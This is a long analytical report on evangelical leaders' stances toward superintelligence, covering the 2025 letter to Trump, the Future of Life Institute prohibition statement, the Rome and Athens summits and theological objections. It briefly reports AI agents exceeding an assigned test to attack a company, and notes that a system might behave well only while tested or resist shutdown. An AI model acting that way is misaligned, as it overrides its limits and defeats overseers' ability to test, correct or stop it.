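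Moore told The Christian Post that he wanted the council to be "non-partisan and merit-based" and independent of lobbyists, with a principal goal other than economic or security dominance. He accepted that profit and security would still motivate decision-makers, but he objected that no one involved would be thinking about anything else.

Such a council could have raised the question of superintelligence early, but it could not have stopped a company from building it. The signers did not propose a law or ask for any power to inspect laboratories or license large systems. If the council had advised against a project, the President could still have let the project proceed.

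Trump does not appear to have formed the council. Chow's review of Christian leaders' efforts on AI policy, written seven months after the letter, mentions the letter but no council. In September 2026 Trump called alarm about AI's dangers a "hoax" during an onstage phone call to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, according to Angelus News' *USCCB creates AI task force, citing Pope Leo's urgent warning*. The remark suggests that he had not adopted the signers' concerns.

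### Winning a race without building the machine

The signers write that America "must win" the AI race and that "there is no alternative". They say they do not want the AI revolution to slow. But they oppose winning "at any cost", and they say people should not build "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control".

Journalists interpreted the letter in opposite ways. Fox News opened its report with the leaders' praise of Trump's leadership on AI. Chow cited the letter as a warning about out-of-control AI and placed its signers among the Christians who oppose Trump's light-touch approach.

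Whether the letter is consistent depends on what winning the AI race means. As Perrigo describes it, Trump sees a race with China to reach artificial general intelligence. America could win that race only by building something close to the superintelligence the signers reject. But winning could also mean having the best medicines, factories and weapons, which a country could achieve with specialised tools. The signers never define the race, though their call to "rapidly develop powerful AI tools" suggests they had tools in mind, in which case the letter doesn't contradict itself.

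This position is still hard to follow in practice, because companies usually develop tools and work toward superintelligence through the same process. A company trains a general system, sells it to chemists and programmers, and uses the income to train a better one. A government that speeds up this process needs a way to tell when the next system will be a superintelligence, and someone with the authority to stop development at that point.

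Suppose an American company tells the President that its next system will probably surpass people at nearly everything, that its engineers cannot promise to control it, and that a Chinese rival is six months behind. The signers' "We must win" is a reason to go ahead, and their "not at any cost" is a reason to wait. The second should prevail, since they introduce it with "However" as a restriction on winning. But they don't say so outright, and a president who wanted to go ahead could find permission in the preceding paragraph.

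Moore called himself "both an AI accelerationist and also an AI alarmist" in his interview with The Christian Post. He wanted America to move faster than any other country so that it and its allies would "dominate this new age", but he also listed "uncontrollable machines" among the risks, along with weapons and the loss of office jobs. He warned that fear could do harm too, saying the United States basically stopped building nuclear power for 30 years because of "bad, paranoid policy".

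Moore's nuclear example is hard to reconcile with the October statement, which he signed five months later. Under that statement, a technology stays forbidden until scientists agree that it is safe and the public accepts it, yet Moore blamed much of nuclear power's trouble on a lack of public acceptance. He could answer that engineers knew how to shut down a reactor, while nobody knows how to shut down a superintelligence. That is a fair distinction, but he would then have to explain how the public should tell a reasonable fear from a paranoid one.

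### Two readings of one clause

The phrase "that nobody knows how to control" is ambiguous. It could describe all autonomous machines smarter than humans, in which case the signers oppose all of them. Or it could limit the signers' opposition to the machines that nobody knows how to control, in which case a smarter-than-human machine that somebody did know how to control would be acceptable.

Grammar favours the narrow reading, since a careful writer who meant the broad one would normally put a comma before the clause and use "which". The rest of the letter also supports the narrow reading. The signers say that creating an intelligence beyond human capabilities raises theological and ethical questions that people must consider thoughtfully, and there would be less to consider if the signers had already decided against creating one.

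For now, the choice between the two readings makes no practical difference, because both forbid all such machines if nobody can control any of them. It will matter when a company announces that it has solved the problem. Someone who took the clause narrowly would ask for the evidence and might then agree, whereas someone who thought such machines uncontrollable by nature would assume the company was mistaken.

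The clause also doesn't say who decides whether a system can be controlled. A laboratory's chief engineer may sincerely believe that he knows how to control his system, and so conclude that the sentence doesn't apply to it. The word "autonomous" leaves another gap, since a company could build a machine that outthinks everyone but only answers questions. That machine would not be autonomous, at least at first, although a person who followed all its advice might still be handing over most of the decisions.

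### The argument from China and its reply

Many Americans who accept that superintelligence is dangerous still think their country should build it, because they expect China to build it otherwise. They assume that somebody will build it as soon as it becomes possible, and that whoever has it first will gain a large and perhaps permanent advantage in war and commerce. They therefore want America to be first, and they think any limit that slows American companies helps their rivals. Perrigo noted that David Sacks, who was Trump's AI czar, warned that even ordinary regulation would threaten America's position in the race.

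Evangelicals can accept this argument while holding a very dark view of the technology. Joseph Hutchinson, the South Carolina Baptist pastor who told his congregation that "AI wants to be God", agrees with Trump that America shouldn't slow down and risk letting China get ahead, according to Mint. He expects the events of Revelation to happen either way. He said AI's part in them "doesn't scare me", though he is troubled for people who aren't ready.

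The usual reply is that the argument assumes the winner will control the superintelligence it builds. When Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, signed the October statement, he wrote that neither country "wins" if it builds something vastly smarter than itself that it "demonstrably cannot control". Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI blogger who writes as thezvi, quotes him in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. If Harris is right, it matters very little which country builds the system, because neither government will be able to control it.

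This argument works well against racing toward an uncontrollable machine, but it is a weaker case for America stopping alone. Suppose the first superintelligence has a 20% chance of escaping its makers' control, whoever they are. If America stops and China continues, the risk is still 20%, and if the machine doesn't escape, China controls a superintelligence. An American halt makes the world safer only if it also slows China, perhaps because Chinese laboratories learn from American ones, or if China agrees to stop too.

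So the reply leads to an agreement between the two countries, which Harris thinks is possible. He wrote that President Xi personally asked for his last meeting with President Biden to include a commitment that neither country would use AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons. The example shows that the two governments can recognise a common danger, but that promise was easy to make because neither side had much to gain from letting a computer launch missiles. Superintelligence would be harder to give up because powerful people in both countries want it.

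Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who criticised the October statement, raised the problem of enforcement. He argued that without worldwide coordination, countries would build superintelligence soon after it became feasible, and that coordination would require a global organisation with what Mowshowitz summarises as "essentially unchecked power". Mowshowitz denied that these were the only choices but did not describe a third. The doctrine of the Fall gives evangelicals their own reason to take Ball's argument seriously.

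Taken literally, the May letter's statement that "There is no alternative" rules out the agreement that the reply depends on. The signers could support that agreement only if they meant a race to build useful tools, since two countries can compete on tools while both refuse to build superintelligence that can't be controlled.

### The October 2025 statement

The Future of Life Institute launched its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) covered the launch that day. The press release on the institute's website is now dated 27 March 2026, which has misled some readers.

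The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would stay at least until most scientists agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the project has "strong public buy-in". The institute reported 71,390 signatures by July 2026, including 5,000 from a parallel petition.

The signers want to prohibit the development of superintelligence, so a company could not comply by building it and keeping it in a locked laboratory. Bloomberg's report made this less clear by describing a ban until the technology "can be deployed safely".

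The institute gives two definitions of the superintelligence that the ban covers. In its press release, superintelligence is AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. On the page that people sign, it is AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A system that beat everyone at law, medicine and mathematics but did poorly at some other kinds of thinking might meet only the looser definition. The stricter one is the fairer guide to what the signers agreed to, because it appears beside the statement.

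They also wrote "not lifted before", which makes the two conditions a minimum. Governments could lift the ban once both were met, but the sentence doesn't require them to. Most signers presumably expect the ban to end at that point. Still, a person who thinks nobody should ever build superintelligence could sign in good faith, and his signature wouldn't show that he held that view.

#### Scientific consensus

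The first condition requires agreement that the work "will" be safe, not merely that it could be. It doesn't specify which scientists count or how many may dissent. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who signed, set a standard that few technologies would meet. According to Hardin, he said scientists must find out how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people", either through the systems' own misaligned aims or through human malice. Mowshowitz, who also signed, doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for lowering the risk to an acceptable level, as people do with most other things.

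Events since then have made consensus look more distant. Angelus News reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slower progress after OpenAI's AI agents went beyond their assigned test and attacked the company Hugging Face. He wrote that a swarm of more capable but similarly misaligned agents could have done catastrophic damage. Few scientists will certify a much stronger system if engineers cannot keep today's systems inside a test.

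Ball's deeper objection to this condition was that he could not see how research would proceed under a rule of "until proven safe". To learn whether people can control a superintelligence, scientists may need to study something close to one, and the ban might stop them from building it. He said he would have kept silent if the statement had simply read "we shouldn't do this ever". This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a signer who once worked at OpenAI, because he had assumed the condition was meant to win over people like Ball.

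Ball's preference makes some sense, because "not until" is a policy that needs officials to run it and tests to apply, while "never" expresses a moral judgement. Tegmark answered that reformers called for an end to child labour before anybody had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that a child labour law is far easier to enforce. Both were right, which suggests that the statement works as a declaration of what people want but leaves most of the legal work undone.

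#### Public buy-in

Under the second condition, even a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe would stay illegal until the public wanted it. That gives churches a part in the decision, since their members are part of the public, and it allows for objections that no safety test could resolve, such as the loss of work.

One reader of Mowshowitz's blog complained that no technology has ever met such criteria, "from fire to the printing press", and that the statement was therefore an excuse to stop AI more or less forever. This is an overstatement, because a technology can have strong public support even if some people panic about it, and many inventions that frightened people at first later won them over. But people came to accept those inventions by using them, and nobody can try out a superintelligence while the ban lasts.

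#### Whether it is a ban

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, said that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". According to Hardin, he described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures on a technology that its own developers say could cause human extinction. He seems to have had in mind something like the rules for medicines, which don't ban new drugs but require trials to show that they are reasonably safe before a company may sell them.

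The comparison helps, but the sentence Russell signed uses the word "prohibition", and it applies while the technology is still being developed. His description also leaves out the requirement for public support, which is not a safety measure and which drug regulators do not need before approving a drug.

He had a stronger case if he meant that the statement would leave ordinary AI alone. The 2023 letter had asked for a halt to training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model. Mowshowitz read the 2025 text as forbidding only steps with a substantial chance of directly creating a superintelligence. He added that people who think superintelligence is far away have little reason to object, since by their own forecast the rule would hardly affect anyone for years. But Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the 2025 statement a "Stop AI" letter.

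### What Moore and Kim added

Hardin names two evangelical leaders, Moore and Kim, among the prominent signers. He does not name Rodriguez or Clay, who had signed the May letter, or any Southern Baptist leader. With more than 70,000 signatures, the full list must include other evangelicals and probably some Southern Baptists, but no senior SBC official publicly backed the statement as Moore and Kim did.

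Moore began his comment by repeating, word for word, the May letter's sentence about developing tools and not uncontrollable machines. He then added that creating superintelligent machines is "not only unacceptably dangerous and immoral, but also completely unnecessary".

This goes beyond the statement he signed, which treats superintelligence as something people might build later, under the right conditions. Moore calls creating it immoral and attaches no conditions. He also drops the phrase about control, so his second sentence covers all superintelligent machines. He therefore probably now reads the May clause in its broad sense.

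Moore didn't say why he thinks it immoral, so it is unclear how far his objection goes. He may object to gambling with other people's lives. In that case his objection would end once the danger did, and he would be no stricter than the statement. If he thinks making a mind greater than man's is wrong in itself, no scientific consensus could make it right, and he would belong with those who want permanent refusal. His remarks about moving fast and his impatience with the nuclear halt make the first reason more plausible. The word "immoral" alone is too little evidence to count him as a firm supporter of "never."

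The claim that superintelligence is "unnecessary" has more argument behind it. If specialised tools can cure the diseases, then people who refuse superintelligence give up very little, and even a small risk of disaster is not worth taking. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who also signed, used the same phrase, "completely unnecessary". The argument directly addresses the main Southern Baptist reason for going ahead, the duty to relieve suffering. But it relies on a prediction that specialised tools will be enough. Some diseases may be too complicated for any tool short of a general intellect, and then people would die because of the refusal.

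Kim's comment is milder than the text. He warned that people who "race to build superintelligence without clear and morally informed parameters" risk undermining AI's potential to relieve suffering. He wanted them to harness the technology to help others, and "not rush to build machines and mechanisms we cannot control". He objects to the rush, but doesn't call superintelligence itself wrong or mention a prohibition. His criticism wouldn't apply to a company that worked slowly under good rules.

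Kim's reason also differs from that of Moore, who fears the machine. At least here, Kim fears that recklessness will spoil something good. He did sign a call for a prohibition, however, and because its text is clear, his signature is better evidence of what he supports than the tactful remark he made alongside it.

### The pro-human declaration of March 2026

The institute's next project with religious leaders was much broader. A coalition of faith groups, labour unions, conservative media figures and progressive organisations drafted a set of principles in several workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify them. Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) dates the meeting to 26–28 January. The coalition published the principles on 4 March, according to *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026).

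*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contains 33 principles, on subjects from child protection to monopolies. One, titled "No Superintelligence Race", nearly repeats the October sentence. It says that development of superintelligence "should be prohibited until" there is scientific consensus and strong public buy-in. "Until" suggests more clearly than October's "not lifted before" that the ban would end when the conditions are met. The scientists now have to agree that the work "can" be done safely, rather than that it "will" be, which is a little weaker because work that can be done safely may still be done unsafely.

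Other principles are stricter because they have no end date. One bans building AI systems that can replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown. Many researchers expect superintelligence to come from AI that improves its successors. If that happened without human direction, the builders would break the declaration even if scientists and the public had already approved of superintelligence in general. Another principle bans designing an AI so that it deserves legal personhood.

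The declaration calls for both human control of AI and human accountability for it, which most earlier church statements had treated separately. It says people should have the "authority and capacity to understand, guide, proscribe, and override AI systems", and that powerful systems must have an off-switch. It also calls for developers to be legally liable for defects, and for criminal penalties for executives responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children or for systems that cause catastrophic harm.

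The declaration's preamble warns of a "race to replace" people in their work and relationships, but the declaration doesn't mention beating China. Moore could therefore endorse it without having to reconcile it line by line with his earlier wish for America to dominate.

The Congress of Christian Leaders is the only prominent evangelical body among the organisations that endorsed the declaration. Its support matters because in October evangelicals had signed only as individuals. But Moore is its president, so its endorsement adds less to his than a denomination's vote would. The G20 Interfaith Forum Association, which is not evangelical, also endorsed the declaration. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* reports that Tegmark found the breadth of the coalition striking at a time of deep political division.

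Kim endorsed the declaration as an individual, with his NAE title beside his name, but the NAE did not join as an organisation. Kelly Monroe Kullberg, general secretary of the American Association of Evangelicals, also endorsed it as an individual, and her group is not among the organisational endorsers either. David Brenner, the attorney who had thought the ERLC's 2019 principles weak on practical issues, signed as a co-founder of AI and Faith. No SBC officer is among the prominent endorsers.

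By the spring of 2026, several evangelical leaders had backed a conditional ban on superintelligence, but almost no evangelical institution had. One reason may be that a president can sign a letter quickly, while an association of 40 denominations has to consult its board, and some of its members may never have heard of superintelligence. The leaders may also have known that their boards would not agree.

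### Whether either man has changed his view

Moore's public position became stricter during 2025. In May he wanted to move as fast as possible, with a council to consider the ethics. By October he had called the creation of superintelligent machines immoral and asked for a prohibition, and in March 2026 he added his organisation's support. The remedy he supported changed, but his view of AI's dangers and uses may not have, since he listed uncontrollable machines among the dangers in his first interview and never withdrew his enthusiasm for tools.

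Kim has kept a softer tone. The day after the October launch, he and Moore were in Rome to sign a joint statement by Christian and Jewish leaders on keeping AI under human control (Christian Daily, *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*). Kim wrote about the statement in the Wall Street Journal the following summer. In an extract from that article, *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* (2026), he argues that markets alone will not protect children, truth or human dignity, and that regulation "can be a guardrail, not a brake".

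Kim's guardrail image is compatible with the October demand for a prohibition, though a prohibition sounds more like a brake, and someone who had read only the article might conclude that he had given up on the demand. A guardrail keeps a car from going over the edge without slowing it on the road. If superintelligence is the edge, Kim can want a barrier there and fast progress on everything else. He has reason to choose the gentler image, since he was addressing business readers and leads an association whose members differ about how much government they want.

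Kim grounded the article in the image of God. In the ancient Near East, he wrote, kings used the idea to legitimise their power, and Genesis "democratizes royal dignity" by extending it to everyone, including slaves. He used this to make the general point that technology exists to elevate human worth. The idea also gives a reason to care who controls a very powerful machine, and it could also support an objection to a handful of companies building superintelligence without asking anybody, but Kim did not make that argument in the passage.

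In October 2026, just after the NAE issued its own AI policy, Kim told the Wall Street Journal, in the article that Mint republished, that the technology was raising "the larger question of what does it mean to be human". He neither repeated nor retracted the call for a prohibition there. Neither he nor Moore appears to have withdrawn his name from the October 2025 statement.

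## The National Association of Evangelicals and other church bodies: human control and regulation

Walter Kim signed the October 2025 call for a prohibition, but his signature did not commit anyone else at the National Association of Evangelicals (NAE). That same week, he signed a second text in Rome with nearly the same demand, and this time the NAE announced it to its members and invited them to read it. When the NAE set out what it wanted from lawmakers, however, it asked for protection against the harms of existing AI and did not mention superintelligence.

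### The Rome summit

About 40 religious leaders, scholars and AI experts met in Rome for two days of talks, according to Deseret News' *Would your favorite AI tool get an F in faith* (2025). They included Catholics, Jews and Latter-day Saints, as well as evangelicals such as Kim, Johnnie Moore and Gabriel Salguero, president of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition. Kristine Torjesen, president of the Christian think tank BioLogos, also signed the statement.

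The signing probably took place on Wednesday 22 October 2025. Deseret News gives that date for its photographs of the signing, and the National Association of Evangelicals gives it for its announcement, although Christian Daily dates the signing to 23 October. The Future of Life Institute also launched its call for a prohibition that Wednesday, so Kim's and Moore's names appeared on two texts on superintelligence released the same day.

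The American Security Foundation sponsored the summit and, according to the Ethics and Public Policy Center's *EPPC President Ryan T. Anderson and Fellow Carter Snead Sign Groundbreaking AI* (2025), organised the statement. The foundation's founder, Tyler Deaton, told Deseret News that AI is "currently the greatest threat to religious freedom". He was worried about chatbots that are biased against religion and about how chatbots talk to children. He said atheists help fund the foundation because they don't want biased models either.

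Deaton planned to have universities grade AI models on how they treat faith, and then to use "our consumer power as people of faith" to make companies improve. This could work for chatbots, since a parent who sees a failing grade can cancel the subscription. It is a poor way to stop a superintelligence, because a company could build one before there was a product to grade.

### A joint statement, not the Rome Call

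The NAE announced the signing under the title "Faith Leaders Unite Behind Rome Call for AI Ethics", but the Rome Call is a different document. According to Religion News Service, the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life drafted it with the Italian government before the COVID-19 pandemic, and companies including Microsoft and IBM took part. Leaders of many religions have since committed to it. It gained sixteen new signatories at a ceremony in Hiroshima in July 2024, according to the Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024).

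Kim signed the 2025 Joint Statement on AI Ethics, which is a separate document from the Rome Call. The Rome Call has six principles: transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. The Joint Statement has five, including two that are not in the Rome Call, accuracy and human dignity. The Joint Statement also cites the Rome Call as an earlier text by Pope Francis. Calvin University catalogues the Joint Statement separately, as Rome Summit on AI Ethics' *Joint Statement on AI Ethics* (2025), and the NAE was also using that name by the following May.

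The mix-up is understandable, because the signing took place in Rome's Chancellery Palace, which belongs to the Holy See, and Paolo Benanti, one of the Pope's advisers on AI, helped open the summit. But a member of an NAE church who looked up the Rome Call by name would find the Vatican's 2020 text and would not learn what Kim had signed about superintelligence.

### Five principles and a red line

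The five principles are accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity together with the common good. The National Association of Evangelicals' report on the summit lists the signers' more specific requests. They want independent evaluation of AI systems, and systems that cite their sources and disclose their limitations. They also want protection for children, and safeguards so that AI doesn't replace human relationships or spiritual authorities.

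Suppose a teenager asks a chatbot whether she should be baptised. On a plain reading of the principles, the chatbot should describe her church's teaching accurately, cite its source and keep the conversation private. It should also refer her to a pastor or a parent rather than act as her spiritual adviser.

A superintelligence could satisfy all five principles. It could be accurate and discreet, and its makers could argue that it served the common good by curing diseases. Forbidding it would therefore require a reason from outside the principles, which the signers give in a separate passage. They observe that companies are racing to build AI that "moves beyond tools", and they call for a "collective moral red line" against building such a system "until we agree it is safe, controllable, and desired by the broader public".

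This is a conditional prohibition that closely resembles the Future of Life Institute's. The signers define superintelligence in almost the same words as the institute's press release and set the same kinds of condition, one about safety and control and one about what the public wants. The drafters in Rome had probably seen the institute's text or worked with people who had.

The institute's signers, however, ask for a prohibition, which suggests a law, while the Rome signers ask for a *moral* red line. A company could respect a moral line voluntarily, and a believer in small government could support it without wanting a new agency to police it. But one company willing to cross the line is enough to make everyone else's restraint pointless.

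The two texts also differ on who must be satisfied. The institute requires a broad consensus of scientists that the work will be safe. The signers in Rome wrote "until we agree", and "we" appears to mean humanity. If most people came to trust a company's assurances while most researchers still didn't, the institute's condition would clearly not be met, but the company could claim that the Rome condition had been. On public support the Rome wording is perhaps stricter, since people can buy into something they would not have chosen, while "desired" means that they want it.

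The passage's last sentence is harder to classify: "Only by remaining a tool for humans can AI truly serve humanity." The signers have just described superintelligence as something beyond a tool, so this sentence seems to imply that a superintelligence could never serve people, however safe it was and however many people wanted it, and therefore should never be built.

The signers could reply that a superintelligence under full human control would still be a tool, and that they meant machines that had escaped control. This is the better reading, because people don't set conditions for building something they think should never be built. But someone who opposes ever building superintelligence could still quote the sentence, whereas the institute's one-sentence statement contains nothing like it.

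### What human control means

The signers want AI to be "secure, safe, ethical, and under human control". They appear to worry about two ways of losing control.

They believe one is already happening, and write that "authoritative AI systems are subordinating human judgment and agency". A parole board, for example, might adopt whatever a risk-scoring program recommends because disagreeing takes time and looks reckless. The members could overrule the program or switch it off at any time, but they have stopped making the decision. This is mostly for people and institutions to fix, by training the board and giving it time to disagree.

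The other danger is a superintelligence that people cannot direct or stop even if they try. A well-trained board would not help, because the problem is technical. Somebody has to know how to build a system that people can still correct when it is more capable than they are.

Independent evaluation is the only request that applies to both. An outside examiner could check whether parole boards ever disagree with their software and test whether a new system obeys an order to shut down. The second test is less reliable because a sufficiently capable system might behave well only while being tested.

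Either kind of control goes further than the accountability Southern Baptists have insisted on. The Rome signers ask for control before a superintelligence is built, so they wouldn't accept a company's promise to answer for its system as a reason to build one. They haven't given up accountability, because they also want vigilance so that AI never replaces moral responsibility.

Torjesen went further than the quoted text on autonomous weapons. In a BioLogos article quoted by Christian Daily, she called for an international ban on "the use of AI to autonomously wage war" and set no condition for lifting it. The ERLC's 2019 principles had accepted lethal AI under human "oversight or review". She also warned of governments using facial recognition to find and arrest religious minorities, where the danger comes from the people controlling the AI.

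### The Athens summit

The foundation held its next summit in Athens in May 2026, the day after Pope Leo published his encyclical on AI. According to the National Association of Evangelicals' *Athens Summit Moves AI Ethics From Principles to Action*, participants reaffirmed the Joint Statement, and Kim said that "AI must be ethical and that people of faith must make it so". Because the statement includes the red line, they reaffirmed that too, at least formally.

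The summit launched Moral Compass, a programme to bring religious and technical people together, train religious leaders, and develop tools for measuring how well AI systems fit ethical and religious values. Church News reported that researchers from Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities presented three studies that found religious bias in current models. The researchers have also built the AllFaith Benchmark, a set of tests with a public ranking of how well AI systems portray religions.

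Gerrit Gong, an apostle of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, spoke first. He acknowledged that AI might equal or surpass people at many cognitive tasks within two to five years, and said these developments "underscore the need" for faith-and-ethics benchmarks. Gong is not an evangelical, but Moore, who attended, said the speech could be remembered for a century.

Benchmarks are a weak response to that forecast. The AllFaith Benchmark is meant to show whether a model describes Judaism or Pentecostalism fairly. That takes knowledge and tact, so a superintelligence would presumably get top scores, and it could still be impossible to stop. Gong came closer to the problem when he listed principles for designing an AI's persona. One was to reduce tendencies toward "will-to-power" and self-preservation, which would make a powerful machine hard to switch off. But he offered this as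 advice to designers, and within seven months the coalition had moved from identifying something that nobody should yet build to discussing how to build it well.

This change of emphasis can reasonably be defended, because universities can now run a benchmark and churches can train their pastors, whereas clergy cannot stop a laboratory. Leaders who learn how the systems work will also be better able to judge later whether anyone has met the red line's conditions. But someone still has to ask that question, and none of the three parts of Moral Compass clearly has that job.

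### What the NAE asks of lawmakers

The National Association of Evangelicals wrote its AI policy page after the Rome summit. It starts from the image of God and concludes that AI must uphold human dignity in its "development, deployment and regulation". The NAE doesn't argue that certain systems should not exist, though someone could use the principle to do so because it covers development. The NAE describes three areas of work in Washington.

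The first is to protect the power of the states to regulate AI. In 2025 Congress considered a proposal to block state and local AI rules for ten years. The NAE wrote against it in June, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. The association then warned that the House might add a similar provision to the annual defence spending bill.

The Future of Life Institute says leading experts expect superintelligence in about ten years, so the ten-year moratorium could have kept states from regulating it until it was too late. But a state would struggle to enforce a prohibition. If California forbade a company to train a superintelligence, the company could rent computers in Texas. State laws work much better for local matters, such as a school's use of chatbots, and the NAE's support for "responsive" state policy is most useful there.

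The second area is sexually explicit material made with AI. The NAE celebrated the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires online platforms to remove such material when someone reports that it was published without consent, and it is following a bill to protect minors online. On 12 February 2026 it published a letter titled "Supporting Survivors of AI Exploitation", which, judging by its title, appears to share this concern.

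The NAE has also addressed chatbots. Before a House of Representatives hearing, it joined other faith-based organisations in asking lawmakers to ensure that algorithms don't reinforce "self-harm, addictive or exploitative patterns". The coalition wanted chatbots to direct people toward human connection and hope.

These are all demands for regulation, and a company could obey every one of them while building a superintelligence. The policy page lists the Rome statement at the bottom, among resources that help believers "think wisely", next to a magazine issue and the podcast with Max Tegmark. The NAE was recommending the statement as reading, not asking Congress to adopt the red line.

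The NAE also omits the red line from its reports on the Rome and Athens summits, both of which list the five principles. Kim did much the same in his July 2026 Wall Street Journal article, where he called the five principles "the moral architecture of the AI age" and described the statement as "only a beginning". A member who relied on these summaries would learn that Kim had asked for honest and respectful chatbots in Rome, but would not learn about the red line.

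It's hard to tell why the NAE didn't mention the red line. Five one-word principles are easy to repeat, and other participants summarised the statement in the same way. Kim may also have judged that Congress would pass child protection but not a ban on superintelligence, or that the NAE's 40 denominations would not all support such a ban. The NAE linked to the full statement, so it wasn't hiding anything. But if it had thought the red line was the most important thing its president had signed, it would surely have mentioned it.

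Kim's argument for giving churches a part in policy also suits the smaller questions better. He wrote that religious traditions have spent millennia thinking about children, truth and human dignity. They have, and this is a good reason to ask a pastor about chatbots for teenagers, but no tradition has experience of controlling something more intelligent than its makers. Churches know as much as anybody about the other condition, whether people want a superintelligence at all, and Kim could have argued this without claiming technical knowledge.

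The Rome statement also has limited authority within the NAE. The association's website has a separate category for resolutions, but the NAE filed the Rome announcement as a "statement", and nothing indicates that the board voted on the text. NAE staff did write that they were grateful "to represent evangelical perspectives", so they regarded Kim as representing more than himself. The NAE has therefore publicly supported a document containing a conditional prohibition, which is more than it did for the Future of Life Institute's call, but it has not adopted the prohibition as its own policy.

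### The policy statement of October 2026

Mint reported that the NAE issued a policy statement on AI in October 2026 but did not describe its contents. Several searches did not find the text, so it is unclear whether the statement mentions superintelligence, or whether it calls for a prohibition or only for safeguards.

The surrounding article does little to settle the question. Tim Higgins, who wrote it, says many faith leaders told him they hope to steer AI to benefit humanity, which sounds more like regulation than refusal. But he was summarising conversations with leaders of several churches, and a person can want to steer most AI while forbidding one kind. Kim's remark in the article about what it means to be human would fit either position.

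If the NAE issued a statement asking Congress to prohibit superintelligence until certain conditions are met, its position would match its president's. Calling for more testing and for protection of children, or listing the five principles again, would not change its 2025 position. Board approval would also matter, because it would make the statement a position of the association's leadership and not only of its staff.

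### Other denominations and alliances

In 2023 Southern Baptist messengers called for care in developing and using AI, as Baptist Standard reported in *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies*. They did not call for a ban. The Alabama Baptist State Board of Missions, the ministry arm of Baptists in that state, took a similar position in November 2026. Yaffee reported that the board reminded believers that AI is a tool and does not supersede faith in God or the Bible.

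The signers in Rome also used the word "tool", but to say what AI must remain rather than to describe what it is, as the Alabama board had, because they thought companies were trying to make it into something else. A Baptist who is sure that AI will always be only a tool doesn't need a red line. If the Rome signers are right about what the companies intend, the Alabama description is accurate for today's products but may not be for later ones.

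BioLogos is perhaps the clearest case of an organisation supporting the red line, because Christian Daily describes Torjesen as signing on its behalf. However, it is a think tank with no member churches to consult. Moore's Congress of Christian Leaders endorsed the similar demand in the March 2026 declaration. Neither Salguero's signature in Rome nor Doug Clay's on the letter to President Trump is evidence of a vote.

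The formal records of seven other bodies have not been searched: the Assemblies of God, the Presbyterian Church in America, the Lutheran Church–Missouri Synod, the Church of the Nazarene, the World Evangelical Alliance, the Lausanne Movement and the UK Evangelical Alliance. Any of them may have adopted a text on superhuman AI, so they can't be counted as silent. (The Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.), which held a summit on AI in August 2026, is a separate and more liberal denomination than the Presbyterian Church in America.) A text from one of these bodies could carry more weight than a Southern Baptist resolution. For example, the Church of the Nazarene's General Assembly can amend the denomination's *Manual*, which sets out rules of conduct for its members around the world.

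## The case that superhuman AI should never be built

No evangelical denomination, agency or association is known to hold that superhuman AI should never be built, though the records of several large ones have not been searched. A few evangelical writers come close to that position, and others make arguments that could be extended to support it. The arguments rest on the rank of the Creator, human dominion, idolatry, the Tower of Babel and the goodness of work.

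Suppose engineers proved that the AI system in the earlier example, which outdoes every human scientist, would obey every order from the people in charge of it, including an order to shut down. Anyone who objected only to losing control should then drop the objection. Any argument that still applied would support never building such a system, rather than only delaying it.

### Claiming the Creator's place

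Christians believe that God ranks above human beings and that human beings rank above the things they make. A superintelligence would have a greater mind than its makers. According to this argument, anyone who builds one overturns that order and claims God's power to make minds.

In Christianity Today's *How Artificial Super-Intelligence Is Today’s Tower of Babel* (2020), Joanna Ng, a technologist who once headed research at IBM Canada, comes close to arguing that superhuman AI should never be built. She describes a "hierarchical order" between the Creator and his creatures and writes that "any endeavor to defy this hierarchical order is outside the set perimeter", meaning the boundary within which she, as a Christian, forms her views on AI. John Lennox, the Oxford mathematician, was blunter in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), calling the pursuit of superintelligence "the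 race to make God and be God". He contrasted this with the Christian story, in which God became human.

Some AI enthusiasts describe superintelligence in religious terms. The venture capitalist Bryan Johnson claims that "we are building God in the form of superintelligence", according to WORLD's *A reflexive fear of AI doesn’t serve Christ*.

Article 12 of the ERLC's 2019 statement says that no machine can take God's place as the Creator of life. *Image and Artifact*, a 24-article statement that circulates online, gives as a reason that God creates from nothing, while the maker of a machine only rearranges existing materials. In *Superintelligence May Be Smart, but it Will Never Be Divine*, the president of the D. L. Moody Center adds that a superintelligence would "only ever be able to inform, not reveal".

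These replies show that the builders could not replace God, but they do not show that trying to is innocent. A man who plots to seize a throne commits treason even if the plot is hopeless. A more effective reply is to question whether the builders are claiming God's place at all. Johnson may be, but a company that wants better drugs need not think it is making a god, or even a mind.

Parents also sometimes have children cleverer than themselves. *Image and Artifact* holds that God creates each soul directly, so someone could reply that parents don't make the child's mind. But on that view engineers can't make a mind either. They would be building a very capable tool, and the charge that they had made a mind superior to their own would fail.

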